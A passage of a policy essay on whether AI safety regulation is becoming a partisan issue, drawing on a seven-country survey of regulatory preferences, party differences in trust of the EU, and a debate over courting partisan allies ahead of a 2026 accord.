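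Voters' bipartisan opposition to data centres may not carry over to frontier models. People can see a data centre and read their electricity bill, but they cannot check whether a model is likely to escape its developer's control. They depend on experts and politicians to judge that, much as they do on climate. The gap between the parties' voters on catastrophic risk could therefore widen quickly if Republican leaders united behind the president's view, even if both groups still opposed data centres.

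### Opinion in other countries

If American voters are dividing because of their leaders, the left and right in other countries need not divide the same way. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They showed people pairs of imaginary regulations and asked which they preferred. Each regulation put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each affected people's choices.

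Respondents chose regulations that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, about four times the effect of either other feature. The preference was clear in every country except China, where respondents leaned the same way but the difference could have been due to chance. Whether people placed themselves on the left or the right made no difference to their support for regulation or to the kind they preferred. How risky and unpredictable they thought AI was mattered more.

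The finding on ideology combines seven countries, and Americans were only about a seventh of the sample, so the average could hide a division in the United States. The questions also concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, which are easier to picture than a loss of control over AI. The finding still suggests that being on the right does not by itself make people oppose AI regulation. British politics fits this, since a Conservative prime minister held the first AI safety summit and a Labour one now wants an international agreement on human control of AI.

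Some American attitudes to foreign regulators already follow party lines. Anderson and Bishop found that in March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, but only a third of Republicans did. More Democrats trusted the EU than trusted their own country. An American safety law that looked European might therefore lose Republican support for reasons unrelated to its contents.

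### Whether partisan allies help

Safety advocates disagree about whether to welcome partisan support. Those who urge caution argue that a cause identified with one party loses the other's support, and that Republicans may distrust anyone funded by donors who also fund Democratic groups. Climate change became a partisan issue even though campaigners had a popular cause and strong scientific evidence.

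The LessWrong writer garrison (2026) argues in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* that the fear of polarization is mistaken when an issue is as popular as regulating AI companies. He thinks adopting a popular position makes a politician look better without making the position look worse. When Sanders opposed Flock cameras, which record cars' number plates, many people on the right said online that they disliked him but agreed with him. Garrison also notes that Trump gave way on tariffs and on his use of federal forces in Minneapolis after intense partisan criticism. Since Trump is likely to be president for two more years, garrison argues that safety advocates have to make AI matter enough to voters that Trump changes course, and that many of the people with large enough audiences to help are partisans. Garrison would fund groups on the right as well.

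His examples show that partisan pressure can move a president, but not necessarily that it leaves voters' opinions unchanged. Criticism of Trump's tariffs may have worked because people saw the effect on prices themselves. The people who answered Sanders online presumably already disliked the cameras.

The September 2026 accord gives his argument some support, since Trump signed it while the subject was constantly in the news, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax. But the pressure on Trump came largely from AI companies and their employees, and it produced a voluntary promise. A lasting federal law would need the support of at least four Republican senators, whose own voters may by then see the bill as a Democratic one. Democrats need no Republican votes in the states they now control, so the partisan strategy is much less risky there.
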